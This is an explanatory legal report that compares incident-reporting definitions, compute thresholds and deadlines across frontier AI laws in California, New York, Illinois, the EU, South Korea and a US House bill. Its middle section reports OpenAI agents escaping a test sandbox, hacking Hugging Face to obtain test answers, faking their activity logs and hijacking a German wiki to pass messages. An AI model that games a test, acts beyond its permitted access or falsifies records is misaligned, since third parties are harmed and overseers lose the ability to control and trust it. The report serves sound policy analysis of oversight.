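# Incident reporting deadlines, penalties and liability rules in frontier AI legislation

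## The laws compared and the developers they cover

Frontier AI legislation governs the most advanced general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Most of it dates from 2024 or later. Legislators wrote it because they feared that a handful of developers could create models that help someone make a biological weapon, carry out cyberattacks on their own, or escape their developers' control. So far they have mostly required developers to disclose information rather than obtain a license. A developer must publish how it manages these dangers and report serious incidents to a public authority, or risk a fine.

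California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a frontier AI law. The European Union and South Korea have broader AI statutes with special provisions for the largest models, and a bill in the US Congress would create a federal regime. The three state laws share most of their wording, including whole paragraphs of definitions, so their differences are easy to find.

### Status and dates

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, was the first of these laws (California Legislature, *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. Developers report incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and only the Attorney General can sue for penalties.

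Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would then rewrite it. The rewrite, a bill numbered S8828, became law in March 2026. It replaced the article that the December law had added to the state's business code with a new one close to California's text. The current version takes effect on 1 January 2027, whereas the first would have taken effect ninety days after enactment. Summaries that rely on the 2025 bill are out of date. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will administer the act.

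The governor of Illinois signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, now Public Act 104-0538) on 6 July 2026. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but two of its main duties, publishing a safety framework and hiring an independent auditor, do not begin until 1 January 2028. The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General share responsibility under the act.

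The EU AI Act is a much wider law, covering everything from banned uses to product safety. Only one part of it concerns "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", its nearest equivalent to frontier models. Duties for the providers of these models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how providers can meet these duties.

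South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, likewise combines support for the industry with rules on many kinds of AI. Its safety duties for large systems apply to those trained with at least 10^26 operations, a threshold the government set by decree. The operator of such a system must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and have arrangements for monitoring and responding to safety incidents.

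The last text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is a bill that Congress has not enacted. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. Its name stands for Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

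| Law | Status, December 2026 | Main dates | Responsible authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | In force | Signed 29 September 2025; effective January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services; Attorney General |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Enacted, not yet effective | Signed December 2025; rewritten March 2026; effective 1 January 2027 | Office within the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General |
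| Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Illinois) | Enacted, not yet effective | Signed 6 July 2026; effective 1 January 2027; some duties from 1 January 2028 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk | In force | Duties from 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office |
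| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, in use | Published July 2025 | AI Office |
| AI Basic Act (South Korea) | In force | Effective 22 January 2026 | Ministry of Science and ICT |
| FRONTIER Act (US federal) | Bill, not enacted | Introduced 23 July 2026 | Would be an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, with federal and state attorneys general |

### Which developers, which duties

The state laws define a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on broad data, has a general purpose and can adapt to many tasks. It counts as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model or begun to train one. In California and New York, a developer that has started training qualifies if it intends to use that much computing power.

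A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. The revenue need not come from AI, so a small research unit owned by a retailer or a phone maker would qualify on its parent's sales. Investment does not count as revenue, so an independent start-up that had raised billions but had few customers would not qualify.

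The laws aim to prevent catastrophic risk, which they define narrowly as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind. The model must have given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight to commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. All three legislatures excluded information that is already publicly accessible from other sources in much the same form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. A fall in a company's share price does not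 count as property damage. Harms from separate incidents are not added together, so a thousand unrelated frauds that cost $2 billion in total would not qualify if none exceeded $1 billion on its own.

"Systemic risk" in the EU AI Act is broader, covering foreseeable harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale, with no minimum number of casualties. The FRONTIER Act keeps the American numerical thresholds but adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons and replaces "expert-level" help with help that is not publicly available.

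The state laws impose basic duties on every frontier developer, whatever its revenue. When it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report with the release date, the intended uses, any general restrictions and a way to contact the developer. It must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it must report critical safety incidents, which the laws define in a closed list. California and Illinois also forbid it to retaliate against employees who raise certain concerns.

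Large frontier developers have the heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which sets out how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Their transparency reports must summarise their risk assessments and how far outsiders took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. This matters because a company may use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it to customers.

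Unlike California, New York and Illinois require a large frontier developer to file a disclosure statement identifying itself and its main owners, and to pay a share of the scheme's running costs, before it may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. Illinois also requires the yearly independent audit. From January 2027, Illinois requires a large developer's transparency report to summarise assessments made under its framework, but it doesn't require the developer to have a framework until a year later. California's law fills most of this gap in practice, because a company large enough to be covered by one act will normally be covered by the other.

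New York's law is the only one of the three with an express geographic clause and a list of exemptions. According to the New York State Senate's text, the law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges and the state's Empire AI computing consortium.

### Does 10^26 still mark the frontier?

Legislators chose a count of operations because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and because in the early 2020s models trained with more computing power tended to be more capable. That link has since weakened. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, co-founder and chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes Claude, published the company's internal training data in a post on how laboratories might pace AI development. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026)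 responded to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Regulation was not its main subject, but the data have direct consequences for these laws. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10^26 operations to train.

If that is right, most of the year's models from one leading laboratory do not count as frontier models under California's law, and would not under New York's or Illinois's.

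The laws could still cover Anthropic, because one model above the threshold makes its maker a frontier developer and Kaplan wrote "most", not "all". Vladimir Nesov noted on LessWrong, in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), that the claim is consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. This inference is plausible, but it is a guess, because Anthropic has not published figures for each model.

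The threshold also determines which models the duties cover. A developer's framework applies to its frontier models, and the developer must publish a transparency report for each new one and report incidents involving them. None of these duties would apply to a Claude model below the threshold, even if it outperformed an older model above it. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents with such models but do not require it. The one exception is in California's whistleblower provisions, which define catastrophic risk by reference to foundation models of any size, so an employee of a frontier developer can report a risk from a smaller model too.

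The state laws don't cover a company that has only ever trained models with fewer than 10^26 operations. California's legislators anticipated this gap in general terms, writing in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation. The more common expectation was that more models would cross the threshold. The law firm Orrick warned clients in *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that advances in computing and heavy investment could have this effect. Spending did grow, but training methods also became more efficient, and Kaplan attributes a good deal of the progress to that efficiency.

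#### What counts towards the total

All three state laws define the total in nearly identical words. It includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on selected examples, and reinforcement learning rewards a model for good answers or completed tasks.

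If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on the original training run and 1.5 × 10^25 on a round of reinforcement learning, the total is 9.5 × 10^25, just under the 10^26 threshold. A second round of the same size brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26 and makes the model a frontier model, even though the developer has not repeated the original run. When a family of models is built on one base, the natural reading is that the count carries over from version to version.

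Later training can matter a great deal. Radar Digital gives Kaplan's figures for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, three successive models with almost the same pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. The models scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. A law that counted only the original training run would leave out whatever produced that rise.

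Kaplan's figure seems to include reinforcement learning. If it did not, the statutory totals would be higher than the published ones. backslashN linked to a clarification to this effect, posted on X from the account of Anthropic's Sam McCandlish. This is a second-hand report of a social media post, and a regulator would want the numbers themselves.

The wording of the laws leaves some questions open. The state laws do not mention the computing power used to generate synthetic training data with another model, whereas the EU AI Act's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, list synthetic data generation among the activities that count. On a literal reading of the state laws, a developer could train a small model on the output of a very large one and count only the small model's own training. A company that lightly adjusts someone else's frontier model probably does not become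 a frontier developer in California or New York, because the definition there covers only a person who has used, or intends to use, the required amount of computing power.

#### Other places to draw the line

The EU's threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 training operations. A general-purpose model above it is presumed to have the high-impact capabilities that bring it under the systemic-risk rules. The provider may argue that its model does not present such risks, and the Commission may designate a model below the threshold on other evidence, such as its capabilities or number of users. The EU rules have no revenue test. A Claude model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, for example, would be presumed covered in the EU but would not be covered in California.

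Anthropic (2026) proposed the same lower figure in its Advanced AI Framework in June, six months before Kaplan's post. Its proposed law would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic added that dangerous models may come to need less computing power, and that a threshold based on capabilities might then make sense.

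The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, also has a spending test, but a different one. To count as a large frontier developer, a company must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. "Very large" developers, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire a federally licensed organisation to assess their safety measures continuously. The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups that the state laws treat as small. It would not cover companies that train only efficient models below the 10^26 threshold, because the bill keeps that threshold for defining a frontier developer.

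The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Yet the same section would require officials to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which are a reason to lower the thresholds.

California is reviewing its definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update them. The department must consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It must also align with any federal definition as far as that suits the law's purposes. The department's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page has a form for public comments.

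Those criteria conflict. A computing power threshold is simple to state and a developer can plan around it, while nobody knows a model's capabilities for certain until it exists. But computing power has proved hard to check from outside. Nesov had put the original training of one series of Claude models at about 3 × 10^26 operations, and revised the estimate sharply after Kaplan's post. Lowering the threshold would be the easiest fix, and the revenue test would still exempt small companies from the heavier duties. However, the department can only recommend this change. The legislature would have to make it, and New York and Illinois, whose statutes use the same figure, would each have to change theirs separately.

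## Which events must be reported

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, which all three states define as the same four kinds of event. Developers have no duty to report events that are not on this list. Three of the four kinds apply only after someone has been harmed or losses have passed $1 billion. The other, which concerns models that deceive their developers, is the only one that covers near misses, meaning events that could have led to serious harm but did not.

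### The four kinds of critical safety incident

The first incidents listed in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) involve model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. A developer must report unauthorised access to the weights, modification of them, or their exfiltration (copying them out of the company's systems), but only if this "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the country's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell the state unless someone later used the stolen model to injure at least one person.

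The injury condition appears to apply to unauthorised access, modification and exfiltration alike, because all three share one object, "the model weights", and the condition comes after it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) also counts this entry among those that require actual harm. A lawyer might still argue that the condition applies only to exfiltration, the last item before it, so that a developer would have to report any unauthorised access.

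The next entry is harm resulting from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk". The thresholds are more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, so this is the only entry under which financial loss alone can require a report. The wording leaves some doubt about whether smaller disasters count. Suppose a model gives expert-level help to someone who releases a chemical weapon and kills twelve people. One could argue that a catastrophic risk materialised, since the attack might have killed hundreds, and that the twelve deaths are the resulting harm. Arnold and Llerena take the stricter view that the harm itself must reach the threshold. Their reading is more natural, although a cautious developer would report such an attack anyway.

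Loss of control of a frontier model is also a critical safety incident, again only if it causes death or bodily injury. The statutes do not define loss of control. Stolen data, damaged equipment and financial losses below the catastrophic threshold are not enough to make it a critical safety incident. A model could run unsupervised on another company's servers for a month without creating a duty to report under this entry, if it injured no one.

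The deception entry requires no harm, but it has four conditions, and an event must meet all of them:

- The model uses deceptive techniques against its own developer. Deceiving a customer or the public is not enough.
- It does so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.
- This happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour. Researchers often build tests that tempt a model to deceive them, and the exclusion spares developers from reporting every positive result.
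- The manner of the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

Press summaries sometimes leave this entry out. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* said the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm. New York's rewritten act has the same four entries, according to the New York State Senate's text, and Arnold and Llerena found the Illinois definition identical. California's whistleblower chapter defines incidents slightly more broadly, but that definition does not expand what developers must report.

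### Wider definitions in the EU, Congress and New York's first bill

In the EU, providers of the largest general-purpose models must report "serious incidents". Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes: a death or serious harm to someone's health; a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition sets no minimum number of victims, but one of these outcomes must occur, so near misses are excluded. The fundamental-rights outcome has no American counterpart. If a model unlawfully discriminated against job applicants, for example, the incident could be reportable in the EU but not in California.

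Legislators wrote the definition with AI systems in mind, such as medical devices or hiring tools, and how it applies to general-purpose models is less settled. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on serious incidents covers high-risk systems and expressly excludes the separate duty for general-purpose models. Most of the detail for those models is in the Code of Practice. Its reporting schedule includes serious cybersecurity breaches, which Article 3(49) does not list, and gives cyberattacks and the exfiltration of model weights as examples. A company that has signed the Code would therefore have to report a serious theft of weights even if it injured nobody, while a non-signatory could argue that the Act's own definition requires less.

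The FRONTIER Act, the bill in Congress, starts from the same four types of reportable incident as the state laws. The House text removes the injury condition from two of them, so that any unauthorised access to the weights and any loss of control would count, and leaves the other two almost unchanged. This would make most serious near misses reportable, although the bill, like the state laws, does not define loss of control.

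New York's legislature went further in the version of the RAISE Act that it first passed, in June 2025. That bill required reports of "safety incidents". The term covered any known case of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, brought about in specified ways. It also covered four other kinds of event, provided that they gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm:

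- a frontier model acting autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- theft, escape, accidental release or malicious use of the model's weights, or unauthorised access to them;
- a critical failure of technical or administrative controls;
- unauthorised use of the model.

Before the 2026 rewrite, evidence of increased risk was enough to require a report in many kinds of cases. The rewrite kept a version of that standard only for deception.

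### The Hugging Face incident under each definition

An incident in July 2026 shows how much these differences matter. OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had turned off some of the safeguards that protect its public products and had confined the models to an isolated environment with no direct internet access. According to OpenAI (2026), the models got out and inferred that Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the test. They then broke into its production systems to get the answers, though nobody had instructed them to attack it.

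Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and announced it on 16 July. In a statement quoted by KQED, it described more than 17,000 automated actions and said they matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

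OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) attributed most of the activity to an internal research model it had never meant to release. Agents running on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset. The agents obtained what OpenAI called limited private data. Drawing on Hugging Face's findings, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that they reached five customer datasets, a database, internal credentials and some source-code repositories. Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes in the software it shipped, and the intrusion injured nobody.

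OpenAI's statements don't include the total compute used to train the models involved, so the conclusions under the American definitions assume that at least one model exceeded the threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Definition | Theft of weights that injures nobody | Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|---|
| State laws: weights, catastrophic harm, loss of control | Outside | Plainly outside |
| State laws: deception | Outside, unless the model deceived its developer and met the other conditions | Arguably inside |
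| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Outside, unless one of the four outcomes follows | Probably outside |
| EU Code of Practice | Inside, if serious | Inside by its nature, but lawyers dispute whether the Act reaches internal tests |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Inside | Inside on the ordinary meaning of "loss of control" |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Inside, if it shows increased risk of critical harm | Very probably inside |

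#### The deception test

In July, Arnold and Llerena assessed each condition of the deception entry. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI by bypassing its restrictions and trying to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might equally have been using every means available to solve the task, and nothing public then showed that they had tried to hide what they were doing. The evidence has since become stronger. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying the records that a developer uses to monitor a model closely matches what the entry describes.

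California's law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit deception aimed at subverting the developer's controls, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking skill. The exclusion is therefore a weaker defence than KQED suggested when it wrote that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. For the same reason, Arnold and Llerena considered the requirement that the behaviour occur outside such an evaluation arguably met. According to OpenAI's August account, agents had already got around restrictions on internet access and on communicating with each other during training runs in May and June. The exclusion would not apply to training runs.

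The hardest condition is "materially increased catastrophic risk", and a court could reasonably decide either way on whether this incident met it. Arnold and Llerena doubted that an intrusion with limited financial damage and no injuries showed an increased risk of mass death or a billion-dollar loss. But the definition of catastrophic risk specifically mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and this incident involved both. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the world.

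California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, has taken the narrow view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. It is unclear from either remark which condition was missing. Snow's answer also carries less weight because he gave it sixteen days before OpenAI and METR published their findings.

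#### The European and proposed American tests

Under Article 3(49), a model-hosting platform is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, and the disruption was not irreversible. The best argument that the breach was a serious incident is that, if the private data included personal information, access to it might have violated data-protection obligations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) applies a looser test in its public database of AI incidents. Its AI-generated entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), classified the breach as an incident because it compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. The Commission's draft guidance is meant to align with the OECD's framework where possible, but it can't remove the words "serious and irreversible" from the Act.

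The Code of Practice fits the facts better, since an autonomous intrusion into another company's production systems is a cyberattack on any reading. But it is unclear whether the Act applied, because it exempts research and testing that take place before a model reaches the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers believe this exempts the tests. But *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument for exemption is strongest for the unreleased prototype, and would be weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol if that model was already on the EU market.

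The incident would probably be reportable under the FRONTIER Act, which uses the phrase "loss of control" without qualification. Agents that leave their test environment, reach the internet and attack a third party are out of their developer's control in the ordinary sense. A developer could still contest this. OpenAI wrote in its August account that the capabilities of today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible, but did not state that this had been one.

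Under the RAISE Act as first passed, the incident would have counted as both autonomous behaviour that no user had requested and a critical failure of technical controls. The developer would then have had to decide whether it gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The last condition in the deception entry is similar, but that entry also requires proof of deception.

#### Reports to authorities

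No report of the incident to California's emergency office is publicly known, but one could have been filed without becoming public, because SB 53 exempts such reports from public-records requests. KQED reported that OpenAI told Bloomberg it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in effect.

In Europe, OpenAI briefed the Commission privately before the incident became public, according to officials cited in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The officials did not mention a formal serious-incident report. OpenAI later filed an incident report about a different event, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* noted that neither OpenAI nor the Commission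 had explained which obligation the company was meeting, given that nobody had shown that the takeover caused measurable harm. The filing suggests that a company may prefer to report a doubtful case rather than have to justify not reporting it.

### The case for and against reporting near misses

Governments require incident reports to learn what they would not otherwise know. Arnold and Llerena point out that a law limited to mass casualties and huge losses fails to do this, because officials will hear about such disasters anyway. They add that the deception entry has its steps in the wrong order, because a report is supposed to prompt an investigation, but often nobody can tell whether a model was deceptive, or whether an event shows increased risk, until someone has investigated.

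The events of 2026 support the argument for a wider definition. Anthropic and Meta disclosed unauthorised intrusions by their own models soon after OpenAI did, and Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover those either. The public learned of them because the companies chose to publish. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, revealed the German wiki case, and The Next Web reported that OpenAI's leadership had known about it for weeks before commenting. A wider definition would cover events that a developer notices and keeps quiet, though it would not help with those the developer fails to notice.

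Data-protection law already has a lower threshold for reporting. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company to notify the regulator of a personal data breach, even if nobody has suffered a loss, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this system with the AI Act's and notes the Commission's position that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

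The practical objection to a broad duty to report every evasion of a control is that it could produce thousands of filings. Arnold and Llerena themselves cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Incidents would also be hard to count. According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found the improvised message board in the OpenAI case and 700 joined the attack, which a developer might reasonably describe as one incident or as hundreds. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists the triage of incident information among the design choices that will shape California's system for years.

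Each report takes little work, however. SB 53 requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether the model was in internal use. Arnold and Llerena propose matching the effort to the severity. A simple notice would come first, with details later if officials want them, and periodic or aggregated reports would cover less urgent events. They would use the narrow categories only for more demanding disclosures.

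Confidentiality is a more serious concern. An honest account of how a model escaped may describe unpatched software flaws, and a leak could help attackers. Arnold and Llerena accept that a broader duty would need clear rules on secrecy. They also warn of a perverse incentive, since a company that tests its models thoroughly will find more to report. They propose minimum standards for testing, so that a developer can't avoid reports by looking less closely.

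Supporters of narrow definitions also value legal certainty. Large frontier developers face fines for failing to report, so they need to know in advance which events they must report, and an injury is easier to identify than an increase in risk. This is a good argument against the open-ended wording of New York's first bill. It gives little support to the current laws, though, because their provision on deception is at least as hard to apply.

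OpenAI suggested a middle course in August. It asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to count as a serious incident any conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reported the proposal, which came eighteen days after Hugging Face's chief executive called for mandatory disclosure. OpenAI's wording would clearly cover the Hugging Face intrusion. It would probably not cover the German wiki, where the agents are not known to have compromised any confidential information, and it would not cover the theft of OpenAI's own weights. The FRONTIER Act treats weights more simply. Such thefts should be rare, and a developer can recognise one without a theory of risk, so the arguments about volume and certainty give little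 reason to delay reporting until someone has been injured.

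## How long developers have to report

Once a developer learns of an event that meets one of these definitions, it has 15 days to tell the authorities in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The trigger, the fact or state of knowledge that starts the clock, can matter as much as the length of the deadline. A developer that takes a month to conclude that an incident has happened may still file on time if the clock starts only when it reaches that conclusion.

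| Law | Window | Trigger | Recipient | Required contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | "Discovering" the incident | Office of Emergency Services | Date; reasons the event qualifies; short description; whether it involved internal use |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | A determination, or facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | Office within the Department of Financial Services | The same four items |
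| Illinois act | 72 hours | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | Emergency management agency and Attorney General | Date; reasons; short description |
| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | Awareness of the model's involvement | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Seven items, with more to follow |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | 72 hours | Facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Date; reasons; whether it involved internal use; anything regulations add |

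### The American windows

The California statute, as published by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires a report "within 15 days of discovering the critical safety incident" but does not define "discovering". Developers and members of the public file reports through a secure online portal. The portal's web page, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, lists what they can submit but gives no guidance on when an incident counts as discovered.

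The New York State Senate's *§ 1422. Reporting* (2026) requires the developer to report within 72 hours of either "a determination that a critical safety incident has occurred" or learning facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has.

Illinois has only the reasonable-belief trigger, and the developer must send its report to two offices. Under the Illinois General Assembly's text, the reporting form must have the same four fields as in the other states, but the sentence that sets out the developer's duty lists only three, omitting whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A developer that left that field blank would arguably have complied, even though officials are least likely to hear about incidents of that kind from other sources.

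Published summaries obscure these differences. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden, states that the Illinois window matches New York's. The two windows are the same length but have different triggers. The note also gives New York a 100-person casualty threshold, which comes from the act's first version.

The FRONTIER Act's trigger is worded almost identically to Illinois's. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to set up a reporting channel and could expand what reports must contain by regulation.

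### The EU's graded windows

The EU AI Act itself sets no number of days for general-purpose models. Article 55(1)(c) requires their providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code of Practice supplies the numbers, in a commitment that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents* reproduces in full. A company that has signed the Code must send an initial report within:

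- two days, if its model led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days, for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days, for a death;
- 15 days, for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights.

A blackout has a shorter reporting window than a death, so the windows don't depend only on how serious the harm is. This may be because a disruption can spread while officials wait, whereas it takes time to work out whether a model contributed to someone's death. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked*, the Act's separate rules for high-risk AI systems also use windows of two, ten and 15 days. The Code added the five-day window for cybersecurity.

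The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved. The duty to report also applies if the signatory only suspects a causal link "with reasonable likelihood". The Code allows late reports "in exceptional circumstances" but gives no examples.

An EU report takes much more work than an American one. The initial version must give the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the available evidence of the model's involvement, the company's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. The company must also note anything it does not yet know. It must send an updated report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then a final report within 60 days that analyzes the root cause and any related patterns, such as near misses. The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to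 Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

The three state laws have no equivalent of these follow-ups. A developer that learns more after its first report "may file an amended report" but does not have to.

A company that has not signed the Code is bound only by the requirement to report "without undue delay". It could defend a report filed on day 20 by arguing that the investigation was difficult, though the Commission could answer that the Code shows what the rest of the industry considers feasible.

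### When does the clock start?

#### New York's "or"

New York's clause can be read in two ways. Suppose a developer's security team has strong evidence of an incident on a Wednesday, and the company's safety committee confirms it the following Monday. On the strict reading, the developer must meet whichever deadline comes first, so it must count from Wednesday. On the lenient reading, meeting either deadline is enough, so the developer may count from Monday.

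The lenient reading has reasonable support in the text. A developer can hardly determine that an incident has occurred before it has facts that support a reasonable belief, so under the strict reading the words about a determination have almost no effect. Courts prefer interpretations that give every phrase some effect. A company facing a fine would also argue that a court should resolve the ambiguity in its favour.

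The lenient reading would let a developer set its own deadline by choosing when its committee meets. The reasonable-belief clause would then bind only a developer that never made a determination, which would be an odd thing for a legislature to intend. The determination clause still has a use under the strict reading, because a regulator can prove the date of a minuted decision even if the developer disputes when it had enough facts for a reasonable belief. The determination wording may come from existing cybersecurity rules, since the Department of Financial Services already requires the banks and insurers it supervises to report incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred.

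The strict reading is the better one, and a prudent developer would follow it. Commentators have not settled the point. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) repeats both triggers without saying which prevails. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* mentions only reasonable belief, which amounts to the strict reading. The department could resolve the question by rule, since the act gives it broad rulemaking power. California's emergency office has no comparable power over California's reporting trigger.

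#### California's "discovering"

Discovering an incident could mean seeing the first signs of it, reasonably believing that it has happened, or confirming it. The statute's wording favors the developer, because the developer must discover "the critical safety incident" and not merely a suspicious event. For a theft of weights, the incident includes the resulting injury. If a company knew about a theft in January but learned only in June that someone had used the stolen model to hurt a person, its 15 days would start in June at the earliest.

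Deception by a model is even harder to assess, because the developer has to conclude that the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and reasonable engineers could argue about that for weeks. California's reporting section sets no time limit for the investigation, so if discovery means confirmation, a slow inquiry, or one that lawyers keep formally open, postpones the deadline.

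Other American rules address this problem directly. The federal rule on health data breaches treats a breach as discovered on the first day the organisation knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. Under the cyber-disclosure rule the Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in 2023, the deadline ran from when a company determined that an incident was material, but the company had to make that determination "without unreasonable delay". California's legislature could use either phrase.

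The reasonable-belief test in Illinois and New York reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The test depends on what the known facts would support, so a developer can't delay the deadline by declining to draw the obvious conclusion. But the developer must still have learned the facts, and a company that doesn't examine its logs learns very little. None of the three statutes specifies whose knowledge counts, though an engineer may understand an incident days before the general counsel hears about it.

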